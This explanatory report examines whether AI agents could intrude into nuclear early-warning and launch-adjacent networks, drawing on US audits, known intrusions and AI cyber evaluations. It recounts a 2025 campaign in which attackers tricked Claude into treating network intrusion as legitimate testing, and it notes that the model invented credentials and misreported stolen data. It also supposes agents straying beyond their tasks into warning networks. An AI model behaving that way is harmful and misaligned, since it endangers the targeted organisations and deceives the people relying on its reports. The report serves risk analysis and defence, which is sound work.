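# Cyber intrusion by AI agents into nuclear early-warning and launch-adjacent systems

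## What are early-warning and launch-adjacent systems, and how do they bear on a decision to launch?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack, help its leaders decide how to respond, and carry their orders to the nuclear forces. Its early-warning systems are the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect and report missile launches. Many other networks, such as those for intelligence, war planning, maintenance and everyday military communications, cannot launch a weapon but still affect whether and how a launch happens. "Launch-adjacent system" is an unofficial working term for any such network on which a launch decision or its execution depends.

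Most of what the public knows about NC3 concerns the United States. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the American system back to a line of fifty-seven radar stations that the United States and Canada finished building around the Arctic in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile, which those radars could not detect, so the US Air Force completed another set of radars in 1961 and began adding satellites in the 1970s. The system has grown piecemeal since. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an outside estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034.

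These systems have to meet a requirement that specialists call "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, and must never launch without one. These two goals conflict. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) explains that weapons ready to fire at a moment's notice are easier to fire by mistake, while weapons with many safeguards are easier for an enemy to destroy or disable first.

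### From detection to order

A ballistic missile's engines give off a large plume of heat as it climbs. US satellites scan the whole globe for these plumes with infrared sensors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), they would detect one almost instantaneously. Ground stations process the data and send the result to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs; US Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

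Early-warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then judge what the data mean, report the launch to their commanders, and say how confident they are that an attack is under way. The president would probably hear of the launch if their confidence is high, if other intelligence supports their assessment, and especially if the United States is already in a crisis with an adversary.

Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Federation that advisers normally try to confirm what is happening first, then more senior people join, and the president comes last. In a massive surprise attack, the officers on duty would probably bring the president in at once. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the same escalation as a series of secure conferences. The early ones assess the warning, later ones coordinate a response as the evidence becomes stronger, and a final one oversees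 the sending of orders.

Meanwhile, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain should detect the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. Checking the satellite evidence against the radar evidence is called dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Sunlight or a faulty component might cause a false detection by an infrared sensor, but it is unlikely to produce a matching track on a radar thousands of kilometres away.

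Dual phenomenology is a practice for assessing warnings and does not physically block a launch. Hays suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The Federation adds that a president short of time could order a launch before any radar data came in.

The president would probably hear the options from the head of Strategic Command. A military aide who stays nearby carries a briefcase, called the "football", with a book of prepared strikes and the equipment to communicate an order. The president can choose one of these strikes, ask planners for a different one if time allows, or wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card. The code only proves the president's identity, and nobody else has to agree to the order.

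The Command Center turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and could send it within a minute. The message travels by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines because it penetrates seawater. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them by turning their keys together, even if the other three crews refuse. Those missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen minutes to launch theirs. No one can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

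If an attack destroyed the fixed command centres, specially equipped aircraft would take over their work. These backups are meant to ensure that orders can still be sent after real damage, so they do more for the "always" half of the requirement than for a president deciding whether a warning is true.

### The minutes available

A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority puts the flight time of a missile from Russia to the United States at around 30 minutes, and from a submarine near the US coast at perhaps half that. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, starts with a flight time of just under 30 minutes and subtracts the time needed to launch, which he puts at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines (a little less than the Federation's figure). That leaves at most 28 minutes for a land-based launch, or 18 for a submarine launch,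 to detect the attack, assess it, confer and decide.

The president gets only part of that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate less than ten minutes. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a persistent critic of the arrangement, put it at roughly six minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, estimates two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time it takes to establish that an attack is real and the time the missiles need to get away.

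Analysts reconstructed these figures from public information, and much of the spread probably comes from how long each analyst allows for the earlier steps. The figures also all apply to the same worst case, a large attack on the United States that the president wants to answer before it lands. Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in other circumstances, while Hays notes that a regional or hypersonic attack might give only minutes of warning in total.

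### Launch on warning

The worst case is so hurried because of launch on warning, the option to fire nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an adversary knows, so the attack may destroy them if the president waits. Another reason for speed, Blair writes in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, is that the command system is acutely vulnerable. A president who waited might lose the means to give orders.

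Sources use these terms differently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this same option "launch under attack". Hays uses that phrase only for waiting until the first warheads have exploded, and "ride out" for waiting until the whole strike is over. Hays also reports that US plans contain elements of all these approaches, and that the government deliberately keeps its intentions vague because it believes an adversary who cannot predict the response is less likely to attack. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the alert status of the land-based missiles did not change when the Cold War ended.

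Critics of the option point to the false warnings that the United States received during the Cold War. They argue that if a president had answered one of them within the 30-minute window, the result would have been a global nuclear war, whereas a president without the option would have had to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president doesn't have to use the option, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' account of the debate. They add that a president is unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed responses available strengthens deterrence. Congress commissioned a study of ways to give the president more time. In that study, Chambers, Warden and colleagues record separate worries that the United States might launch on a false warning and that it might respond too hastily to a real attack.

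The defenders are right that a president who has the option to launch need not use it. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and bombers could take off in time, so a president who waited would still have weapons to retaliate with. But waiting might also do harm, and the president would have only minutes to judge that risk from incomplete information. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told the Federation that one can have very high confidence in a warning but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty". Bad information would do the most harm in a crisis, when an attack already seemed plausible.

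### Authority and influence

Only the president can order a launch, but many other people shape the decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" as the president's main military adviser, but not in the "chain of command" for a nuclear launch. In that role, the chairman can tell the president that missiles are on their way.

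Computer networks, like people, can influence a launch decision without having the authority to launch. A network may supply the information on which the president acts, and an intruder may be able to alter that information. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons address who has launch authority, but they do not guarantee that the information those humans receive is true.

Launch-adjacent systems affect every stage of the sequence. Lindsay lists several functions that are "not strictly part" of NC3 but matter to it. Leaders use intelligence reporting and political assessment to judge what kind of crisis they are in, and so how to read an ambiguous warning. Missile defence offers limited protection, and some of its radars also serve as warning radars. The sensors, communication links and weapons are products of research, testing and procurement, which must be monitored for tampering.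 Planning networks determine the president's options, and maintenance networks help determine which weapons and sensors are working at the time.

The boundary between NC3 and adjacent systems is unclear, even in official definitions. The Pentagon's list of NC3 functions, which Cortino and Murphy reproduce, includes planning and the maintenance of nuclear forces, so it covers some systems that an outsider might call adjacent. The communications network uses commercial as well as government infrastructure. Hays observes that the military's hardened communications satellites, built and certified for nuclear orders, mostly carry conventional traffic, an example of what specialists call entanglement.

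Shanahan thinks that even the most comprehensive descriptions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) miss much of it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a "staggering number" of others feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. Shanahan particularly worries that an error in one system could spread through others and affect the advice leaders receive, without anyone knowing where it started. This is a warning about how complex systems behave, not a report of an actual event, and Shanahan acknowledges that no current model or simulation captures the whole enterprise in a crisis.

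### Russia and China

The United States publishes handbooks, budgets and congressional testimony about its system. Russia and China publish far less, so outsiders piece together much of what they know from official statements, satellite images and the accounts of former officers. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares who holds the authority to use nuclear weapons in each nuclear-armed state, but that is a simpler question than how a warning reaches that person or how many minutes remain when it does.

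No public source describes the Russian or Chinese launch sequence in nearly as much detail as the American one, but the broad outlines are known. Russia, like the United States, has both warning satellites and ground radars, and its president has a counterpart to the American nuclear football. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for a long time it kept a small force that would have retaliated after absorbing an attack. The US Defense Department has reported in recent years that China is building the satellites and radars for a launch-on-warning option. Shanahan says, without naming countries, that the line between nuclear and other networks is even more blurred in some nuclear-armed states than in the United States. If so, an intruder in those networks could affect something connected with nuclear weapons without knowing it, and foreign analysts would struggle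 to judge what the intrusion had affected.

### What an intrusion can change

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, even if the intruder changes or damages nothing. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a computer or a network, to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction along the way. An agent might break in from outside because someone told it to, or an organisation's own agent might stray beyond its task. Shanahan considers it highly likely that armed forces will adopt agents for operations and intelligence analysis, and warns that the agents' behaviour could become hard to predict or control.

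An intruder may only read information, such as where forces are, what condition they are in, and how an organisation reacts to an alarm. Reading does not change warnings or orders, but it can still affect a launch decision through what the intruder learns, or by alarming the system's owner if they discover the intrusion.

Falsifying information is different because it changes what people in the chain believe. The most dramatic case is a spoofed warning, a deliberate false indication of attack. A doctored intelligence report could also matter, since assessors use intelligence to decide how seriously to take sensor data.

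An intruder can also interrupt a service, so that sensor data, a conference call or an order arrives late or not at all. Leaders may know that something is missing without knowing why. An interruption mainly threatens the "always" half of the always/never rule, while false information mainly threatens the "never" half. But an interruption can threaten "never" too, because a warning screen that goes blank during a crisis may look like the start of an attack.

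An intrusion can have more than one of these effects, sometimes by accident. Hackers make mistakes, as Lindsay points out, so an intruder who meant only to read data may break something. Lindsay also maintains that gaining remote access to NC3 and then controlling it covertly is extremely difficult. Almost every such operation needs custom engineering and a great deal of prior intelligence about its target. Lindsay made that judgement in 2019, before AI agents could do this kind of work.

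### Accidental, inadvertent and catalytic war

An accidental war would begin with a malfunction or a mistake that nobody meant as a hostile act. In 1980, a faulty computer chip generated a false warning of a Soviet attack. If the United States had launched in response, the war would have been accidental.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. Suppose that a government enters a rival's early-warning network to collect intelligence. The rival finds the intruder, concludes that someone is about to blind its sensors, and puts its missiles on higher alert, which neither government wanted. Lindsay adds that secrecy can make such situations worse. A state that has secretly disabled part of an enemy's command system cannot reveal this without prompting the enemy to repair it, so the enemy continues to overestimate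 its own strength and may refuse a compromise it would otherwise have accepted.

A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off or accelerates between two other states. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, for example, a teenager breaks into a US military computer, believing it to be a game, and nearly starts a war with the Soviet Union. A group could also try to start such a war deliberately by forging evidence that one nuclear power had attacked another.

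AI agents do not fit neatly into this scheme. If an agent went beyond its instructions and entered a warning network, its operator could truthfully call the intrusion an accident. But the state that discovered it would see purposeful activity inside a nuclear system, and might have only minutes to decide whether to believe that explanation.

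## Which weaknesses in nuclear-related networks are on the public record?

The public evidence that an intruder could do any of these things varies a good deal in quality. Government auditors and testers have examined real equipment, though seldom the warning and launch networks. The agency that builds American warheads has admitted that intruders got into its computers. The most alarming claims come from studies by outside experts of nuclear systems they could not inspect.

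### Audits and official reviews

Much of the later writing on this subject starts from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The board advises the US Secretary of Defense. A 24-person task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings from officials, intelligence agencies, companies and laboratories. It sorted attackers into six tiers. Those at the bottom exploit known flaws, those in the middle can discover new ones, and those in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The task force thought that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could do that.

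The Pentagon regularly checks that its nuclear deterrent is reliable and ready, but the task force reported that nobody had assessed most of the nuclear systems from end to end against a top-tier attacker. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of this question for land-based missiles. The task force therefore found that the Pentagon did not know how well its nuclear systems would withstand such an attack, not that they had a specific vulnerability.

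The task force's evidence of actual weakness came from military networks in general. In exercises, small "red teams" playing the attacker used tools that anyone could download from the internet, and typically did so much damage that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. The task force also looked for a way to measure how well a given system would withstand an attack, and found none in government, business or universities. Tiny changes to software can have very large effects, and intrusions had often been under way for a year or more before investigators discovered them. An official assurance that a network is secure is therefore a judgement, and people with the same information may reasonably disagree.

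The task force wanted Strategic Command to take responsibility for keeping nuclear communications and forces working under a top-tier attack. In a later study, the board advised that new nuclear weapons systems should not be "networked by default", Federal News Network reported. According to Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, the defence act for fiscal year 2018 required a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command and control would withstand cyberattack, and the act for 2021 required a plan to address the problems identified. Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, suspects that the first assessment worried Congress. Congress later added a fail-safe review, a systematic check for ways in which error or interference could lead to nuclear use. The assessments are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2013 gap remains.

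*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It draws on reports of security tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development, and on interviews with staff from nine major programmes. In nearly all of the weapons tested, the testers found flaws serious enough to stop the weapon from doing its job, mostly by using simple methods. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. In another, the testers made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

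Operators' reactions may matter more for a warning network than the speed of the break-ins. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another deliberately caused a crash, but the operators did not suspect an attack because their system often crashed without explanation. A third system's intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

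It is hard to say how far these results apply to NC3. GAO withheld the names of the weapons for security reasons, so readers cannot tell whether any had a nuclear role. The programmes may also have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the tests were more limited than a real attack would be. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, one team had only 41 hours, and the tests left out whole categories of weakness, such as counterfeit parts. Some programme staff complained that the testers received more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information made the tests more like an attack by a capable enemy.

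Outsiders can't easily check what the Pentagon has fixed since then. The auditors made no recommendations in 2018 that they could later follow up, although they credited the Pentagon with issuing or updating at least 15 policies since 2014. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the most expensive weapon programmes, including the Sentinel land-based missile and new missile-warning satellites. The auditors now track whether programmes complete key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestones. They also found that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. At that pace, a system that enters service in the mid-2030s will be based partly on design decisions from the early 2020s.

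The DoD Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) covered a topic closer to early warning. Congress requested this audit of how well military sites protected technical information about missile defence from insiders and outside hackers. The auditors examined 5 of 104 locations, which were not a statistical sample, DatacenterDynamics reported. They looked only at classified networks because the military did not keep this information on unclassified ones. They found that officials had not applied security controls consistently, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Ballistic Missiles Have Poor Security Controls*.

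The audit covered five sites, so it cannot show how common the problem was at the other 99. Access to technical information might help a thief plan a later attack, but it does not give control of a radar. The public version of the audit omits many details. Public records list at least two of its recommendations as open, one on repairing known flaws promptly and one on detecting intruders. Contractors hold missile-defence information too, so the DoD Inspector General also examined seven companies' sites for *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018).

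The fullest public record of weaknesses and repairs concerns the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains American warheads. NNSA does not run the warning or launch networks, so its systems are only launch-adjacent. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) compared the agency's work with six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring those risks continuously. NNSA followed four of the practices fully and two partly on its ordinary computers, including those for weapons design. It did not fully follow any of them for the equipment that runs its factories and buildings. It followed most of them for the electronics in warheads or in contact with them, but had no strategy for threats specific to weapons. Three of its seven site contractors did not believe their contracts required them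 to oversee subcontractors' security.

NNSA was also still identifying its computerised systems. It estimated that it might have hundreds of thousands of them in its factories and buildings, including about 46,000 at its Kansas City site. By May 2023, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), only one of its eight sites had listed the systems that support its most important capability, assessed the risks to each and identified remedies. NNSA had also found that it lacked a realistic model of the cyber threats to its weapons, and had begun to develop one.

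GAO now lists all nine of its 2022 recommendations as implemented. NNSA completed a strategy for weapons electronics in September 2023 and issued a revised security directive a year later. These improvements consist mostly of directives, plans and a budget case. Readers would need published test results to know whether the systems themselves became harder to break into.

### Intrusions at nuclear organisations

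In December 2020, the Energy Department disclosed that NNSA was among the many victims of the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers whom US officials linked to Russia compromised widely used network software. The department said the malicious code had reached "business networks only" and had not affected NNSA's essential national security functions. It disconnected the software it had identified as vulnerable.

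Lin was not fully reassured. Security specialists often find that an organisation's business and critical networks are connected, even though the organisation says they are separate. Even an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet and other networks, can fail through carelessness. This is a good general reason for doubt, but Lin had no evidence that the intruders had gone further at NNSA.

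Hackers reached NNSA again in July 2025 by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft attributed part of the wider campaign to Chinese state hackers. The Energy Department said the attack had affected a very small number of its systems, and press accounts at the time reported no known loss of classified information. In both cases, the public knows the extent of the damage mainly from statements the victim made within days of the discovery, while investigators were still at work.

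The Defense Science Board points to a 2008 malware attack that seriously compromised classified Pentagon networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, described it publicly two years later. It is a more worrying precedent than an intrusion into an office network, because the Pentagon keeps its classified networks separate from the internet. But Lynn did not say that the malware had reached a system used for nuclear warnings or orders.

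An intrusion into a working warning or launch network would be much stronger evidence. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) stated that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems. In 2021, Lin listed several failures of American NC3, including false alarms and the loss of contact with 50 missiles in 2010, and noted that malicious hackers had caused none of them.

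The nearest cases to an intrusion into a nuclear warning or launch network come from press reports. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) cites reports that the United States got into parts of North Korea's missile systems and made test launches fail, and that somebody hacked German Patriot missiles stationed in Turkey in 2015. Even if the reports are right, neither would be such an intrusion, because the North Korean case concerned missile tests and the Patriot is a conventional air-defence weapon.

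The lack of a disclosed case is only weak evidence that no such intrusion has happened. A government that found an intruder in its warning network would have good reasons to keep quiet, and so would the government that sent it. The Defense Science Board found that Pentagon organisations often classified the details of successful attacks and generally did not share them even with one another.

### What the expert studies add

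Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote their study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had brought together a group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts in 2016. The group met twice and considered four scenarios: warning systems falsely report an attack during a crisis, communications fail, someone tampers with weapons during manufacture, and someone uses a cyberattack to help steal a weapon. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer discuss whether each scenario could happen, and answer "Absolutely" for the false warning.

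Most of Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's evidence consists of accidents, such as the faulty chip of 1980 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, when a satellite mistook sunlight for missiles. They also cite some civilian cases, such as a computer worm that disabled safety displays at an Ohio nuclear power station for five hours in 2003. Accidents like these show that a system can fail in a certain way and that its users may not understand at first what has gone wrong. They don't show that an outsider could cause the same failure, let alone choose when it happens. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer claim only that their scenarios are plausible, some more than others. They think it less credible, for example, that someone could launch a weapon by sending a forged order through the command system.

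Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also make more of the 2013 Defense Science Board study than its text supports. They write that the board concluded the government could no longer guarantee that nuclear weapons systems would always work as designed. The board said that most nuclear systems had not been fully assessed, and its broader loss of confidence was about critical military computer systems as a whole. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review took the opposite view and called the command system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that this could be true only at one point in time, since the threat keeps changing. Neither side could cite a published test of the command system.

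Writing for Chatham House, a research institute in London, Unal and Lewis list thirteen areas of nuclear weapons systems that could be vulnerable, from communications between command centres to laboratories and weather data. The list shows how many networks a nuclear force depends on, but it does not identify a demonstrated flaw in each. Unal and Lewis also judge that attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems are relatively likely and becoming more so, though they give no figure. Some of their examples are open to dispute. For instance, they cite reports that a new British aircraft carrier was using an outdated version of Windows, but also the Ministry of Defence's reply that its systems were up to date.

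Lin relies more on general principles of computer security, testimony from commanders, and test results that GAO published in 2018 than on incidents. Some of the claims are guesses based on experience. For example, Lin thinks it very likely that some important nuclear databases sit in poorly protected files on someone's office computer, but doesn't identify one. Lin also expects security to vary widely across the nuclear enterprise, and judges that the Energy Department's weapons complex appears better protected than the Pentagon's systems. If that is right, the weaknesses that auditors found at NNSA are not the worst in the enterprise, but the public knows more about them.

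These studies broadly agree, but they are not independent. Lin belonged to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's study group, and both Lin and the group drew on the official reviews. Their agreement shows what well-informed people think the audits imply, but it adds little new evidence about the networks.

### Old equipment or new

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system, and experts disagree about whether this will make the system safer from intruders. Senior officers have described the cyber threat to the existing system as "fairly minimal". Lin thinks this is due more to the system's wiring than to its age, though people often say the equipment is too old to hack. Engineers have added modern components, but they connected them through separate, fixed point-to-point links, so the system has few connections to the outside world.

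The military has several reasons for replacing it anyway. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that the system was reliable but that its functioning would be in question in about ten years. Satellites are more exposed to attack than they were in the 1980s, when the last major modernisation took place. Commanders also want a system that would keep working after a limited nuclear strike and let nuclear and conventional forces share information. In 2014, Admiral Cecil Haney, who then led Strategic Command, told senators that the military was moving from fixed links to a network based on the internet protocol, the common rules computers use to address and route data. Many more parts of the command system could then communicate with one another, though the system would not necessarily be on the public internet.

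Lin's main objection is to the new system's complexity. People will ask it to do more than the old one, which usually requires more code, more connections and more users. Each addition creates more opportunities for mistakes that an intruder could exploit, and makes the whole system harder to check. Operators have also spent decades finding and fixing faults in the existing command system, and a replacement would need years of use to build up a similar record.

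James Gosler, a longtime engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who co-chaired the board's 2013 task force, says electronic components have become so complex that nobody can certify any longer that they are free of flaws. An engineer could once check every path through a simple circuit, but this is impossible with a modern processor. Large programs can't be checked this way either, and the F-35 fighter, which is due to carry nuclear bombs for NATO, needs at least eight million lines of code.

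If testing can't show that a part is clean, it matters a great deal who made and handled it. The Defense Science Board reported that counterfeit parts had entered military systems widely through commercial suppliers, and that manufacturers often made the systems' processors abroad in places the Pentagon could not trust. It thought intelligence about attackers would have to make up for some of what inspection missed. Its example came from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union bugged 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad. The United States found out only because a foreign intelligence service tipped it off.

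There is also a good case for new equipment. Lin accepts that a new architecture could bring order to a command system that has grown piecemeal. Designers can build security into a new system from the start, and engineers can repair it more quickly if its makers still support the software. AI tools that find software flaws might help them check the code, although attackers can use such tools too. Old equipment may also seem safer than it is. The Pentagon never tested the security of some older weapons because they entered service before it took such testing seriously. GAO cautions that untested systems are not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones.

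The evidence gives some support to both sides. According to GAO, NNSA officials said that older warheads contain little information technology that is at risk, but that designs due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. The weapons that testers broke into between 2012 and 2017 were new designs, so being new had not made them secure. But the Pentagon had developed them mostly under its older security policies, so the results are weak evidence about a programme that makes security a priority from the start.

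Much depends on whether buyers will accept a system that does less. Lin doubts they will, because users nearly always want more speed, more options and easier connections, and see security measures mainly as an inconvenience. The division of money makes this worse, because the armed services buy most of the equipment and need it mainly for conventional war, while Strategic Command can only negotiate over what the nuclear mission requires. Deadlines add to the pressure. Lin observes that commercial software developers usually put delivery dates ahead of security, and in November 2025 the Pentagon adopted a new acquisition strategy to get weapons into service faster.

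### AI in the command system

AI is one of the functions the military may add. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that the command was exploring AI to help leaders take in information and decide faster, but that AI must never make the decisions itself. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that promise to the warnings and advice that come before an order. These statements limit what AI may do, but they do not identify the warning, planning or communications programs that already use it, or describe how anyone has tested them.

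Unal and Lewis expected AI to help defend nuclear systems against hackers, but also to make those systems more complex. They worried about automation bias, the tendency to believe a computer's output without questioning it. The operators in the Pentagon's weapons tests had the opposite problem, because they had learned to ignore a correct alarm. A commander who uses a program to sort warnings could make either mistake, depending on how often the program has been wrong.

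Such a program would also be one more system to protect from tampering. Gosler's point about complex components seems to apply especially strongly here, because much of an AI model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from instructions an engineer can read. People would have to judge it largely by testing, with very few real nuclear crises to base the tests on.

### A mostly American record

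Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where Congress orders audits and agencies publish parts of them. Unal and Lewis found very little public information about the other nuclear-armed states. Chatham House later published studies of NATO's satellites and command systems, which also cover American allies. The first phase of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's project dealt only with American weapons.

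Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer assume that other nuclear-armed states face similar difficulties. This is reasonable, since all of them use digital technology and few can make every component themselves. But a country with a small force and simple communications might offer an intruder fewer ways in, while one without independent auditors might have serious weaknesses that its own leaders don't know about.

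Even American auditors have published very little about the networks that carry warnings and orders, which matter most for this subject. They have published much more about warhead factories, missile-defence documents and unnamed weapons in development. Much of the test evidence is also old. The detailed results that GAO published in 2018 come from tests that ended in 2017, in which skilled people carried out the attacks by hand over a few days or weeks.

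## How good are AI agents at breaking into networks, and would that carry over to nuclear systems?

GAO's 2018 report described work done by skilled people. Since 2025, AI agents have done a growing share of such work, in government tests and in real attacks on companies and public agencies. All of the published evidence concerns ordinary computer networks. No agent appears to have been publicly tested against a nuclear warning or command network, or even a realistic copy of one, so claims about those networks are inferences from easier targets.

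### The campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is the first detailed account of agents doing most of the work in a real operation. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company has high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They got into a small number of their targets.

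People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. The 80–90% estimate measures the volume of work, and the few decisions people made, such as whom to attack, may have mattered more.

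Claude also sometimes invented login details or reported extracting secret information that was in fact public. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They would be riskier for an attacker in a closely watched network, where a failed login can set off an alarm.

In one respect the campaign is better evidence than any laboratory test, because the targets were real organisations with their normal defences. But most of the attempts failed. Anthropic discovered the campaign because the attackers were using its service. If a group runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer has no such record of what the group does.

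### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first gave it "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must find hidden text by exploiting flaws in a small simulated system. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them.

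AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long series of steps in order. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to control completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to appsecadventures' summary of the results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

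OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of these ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI took this as a sign that progress was not confined to one family of models. In May, a newer version of Mythos completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, the computers that run physical machinery. It is the nearest published test to the factory and building systems at NNSA's sites, although those systems do not detect missiles or carry launch orders.

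AISI tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. These rates correspond to growth of about 2.8 times and almost six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that AISI does not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

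If the older doubling times continued to hold, AI agents would be able to run a campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months, without continuous human supervision, by around 2028 to 2030. The newer figures suggest an earlier date. But both estimates assume that success on test tasks predicts success in long operations, which also require an agent to keep its own computers running, coordinate many copies of itself and avoid detection.

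Restricting access to the strongest models may only briefly delay the spread of their capabilities. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap had since narrowed, though AISI cautions that this trend does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jump by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

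These scores date from spring 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Public tests may not show how much stronger these models are. By July, models were becoming too capable for the existing tests of hacking ability, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), and US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring that ability. Its results would give officials a better picture but would not settle the public argument.

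### What a test range can show

A high score on a range may exaggerate what an agent could do elsewhere. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent can work without trying to hide and try again after a failure. The agent also starts with a foothold in the network, so the ranges do not test whether it could get into an isolated one. And the designers have made sure that a route to the end exists, which may not be true of a real network.

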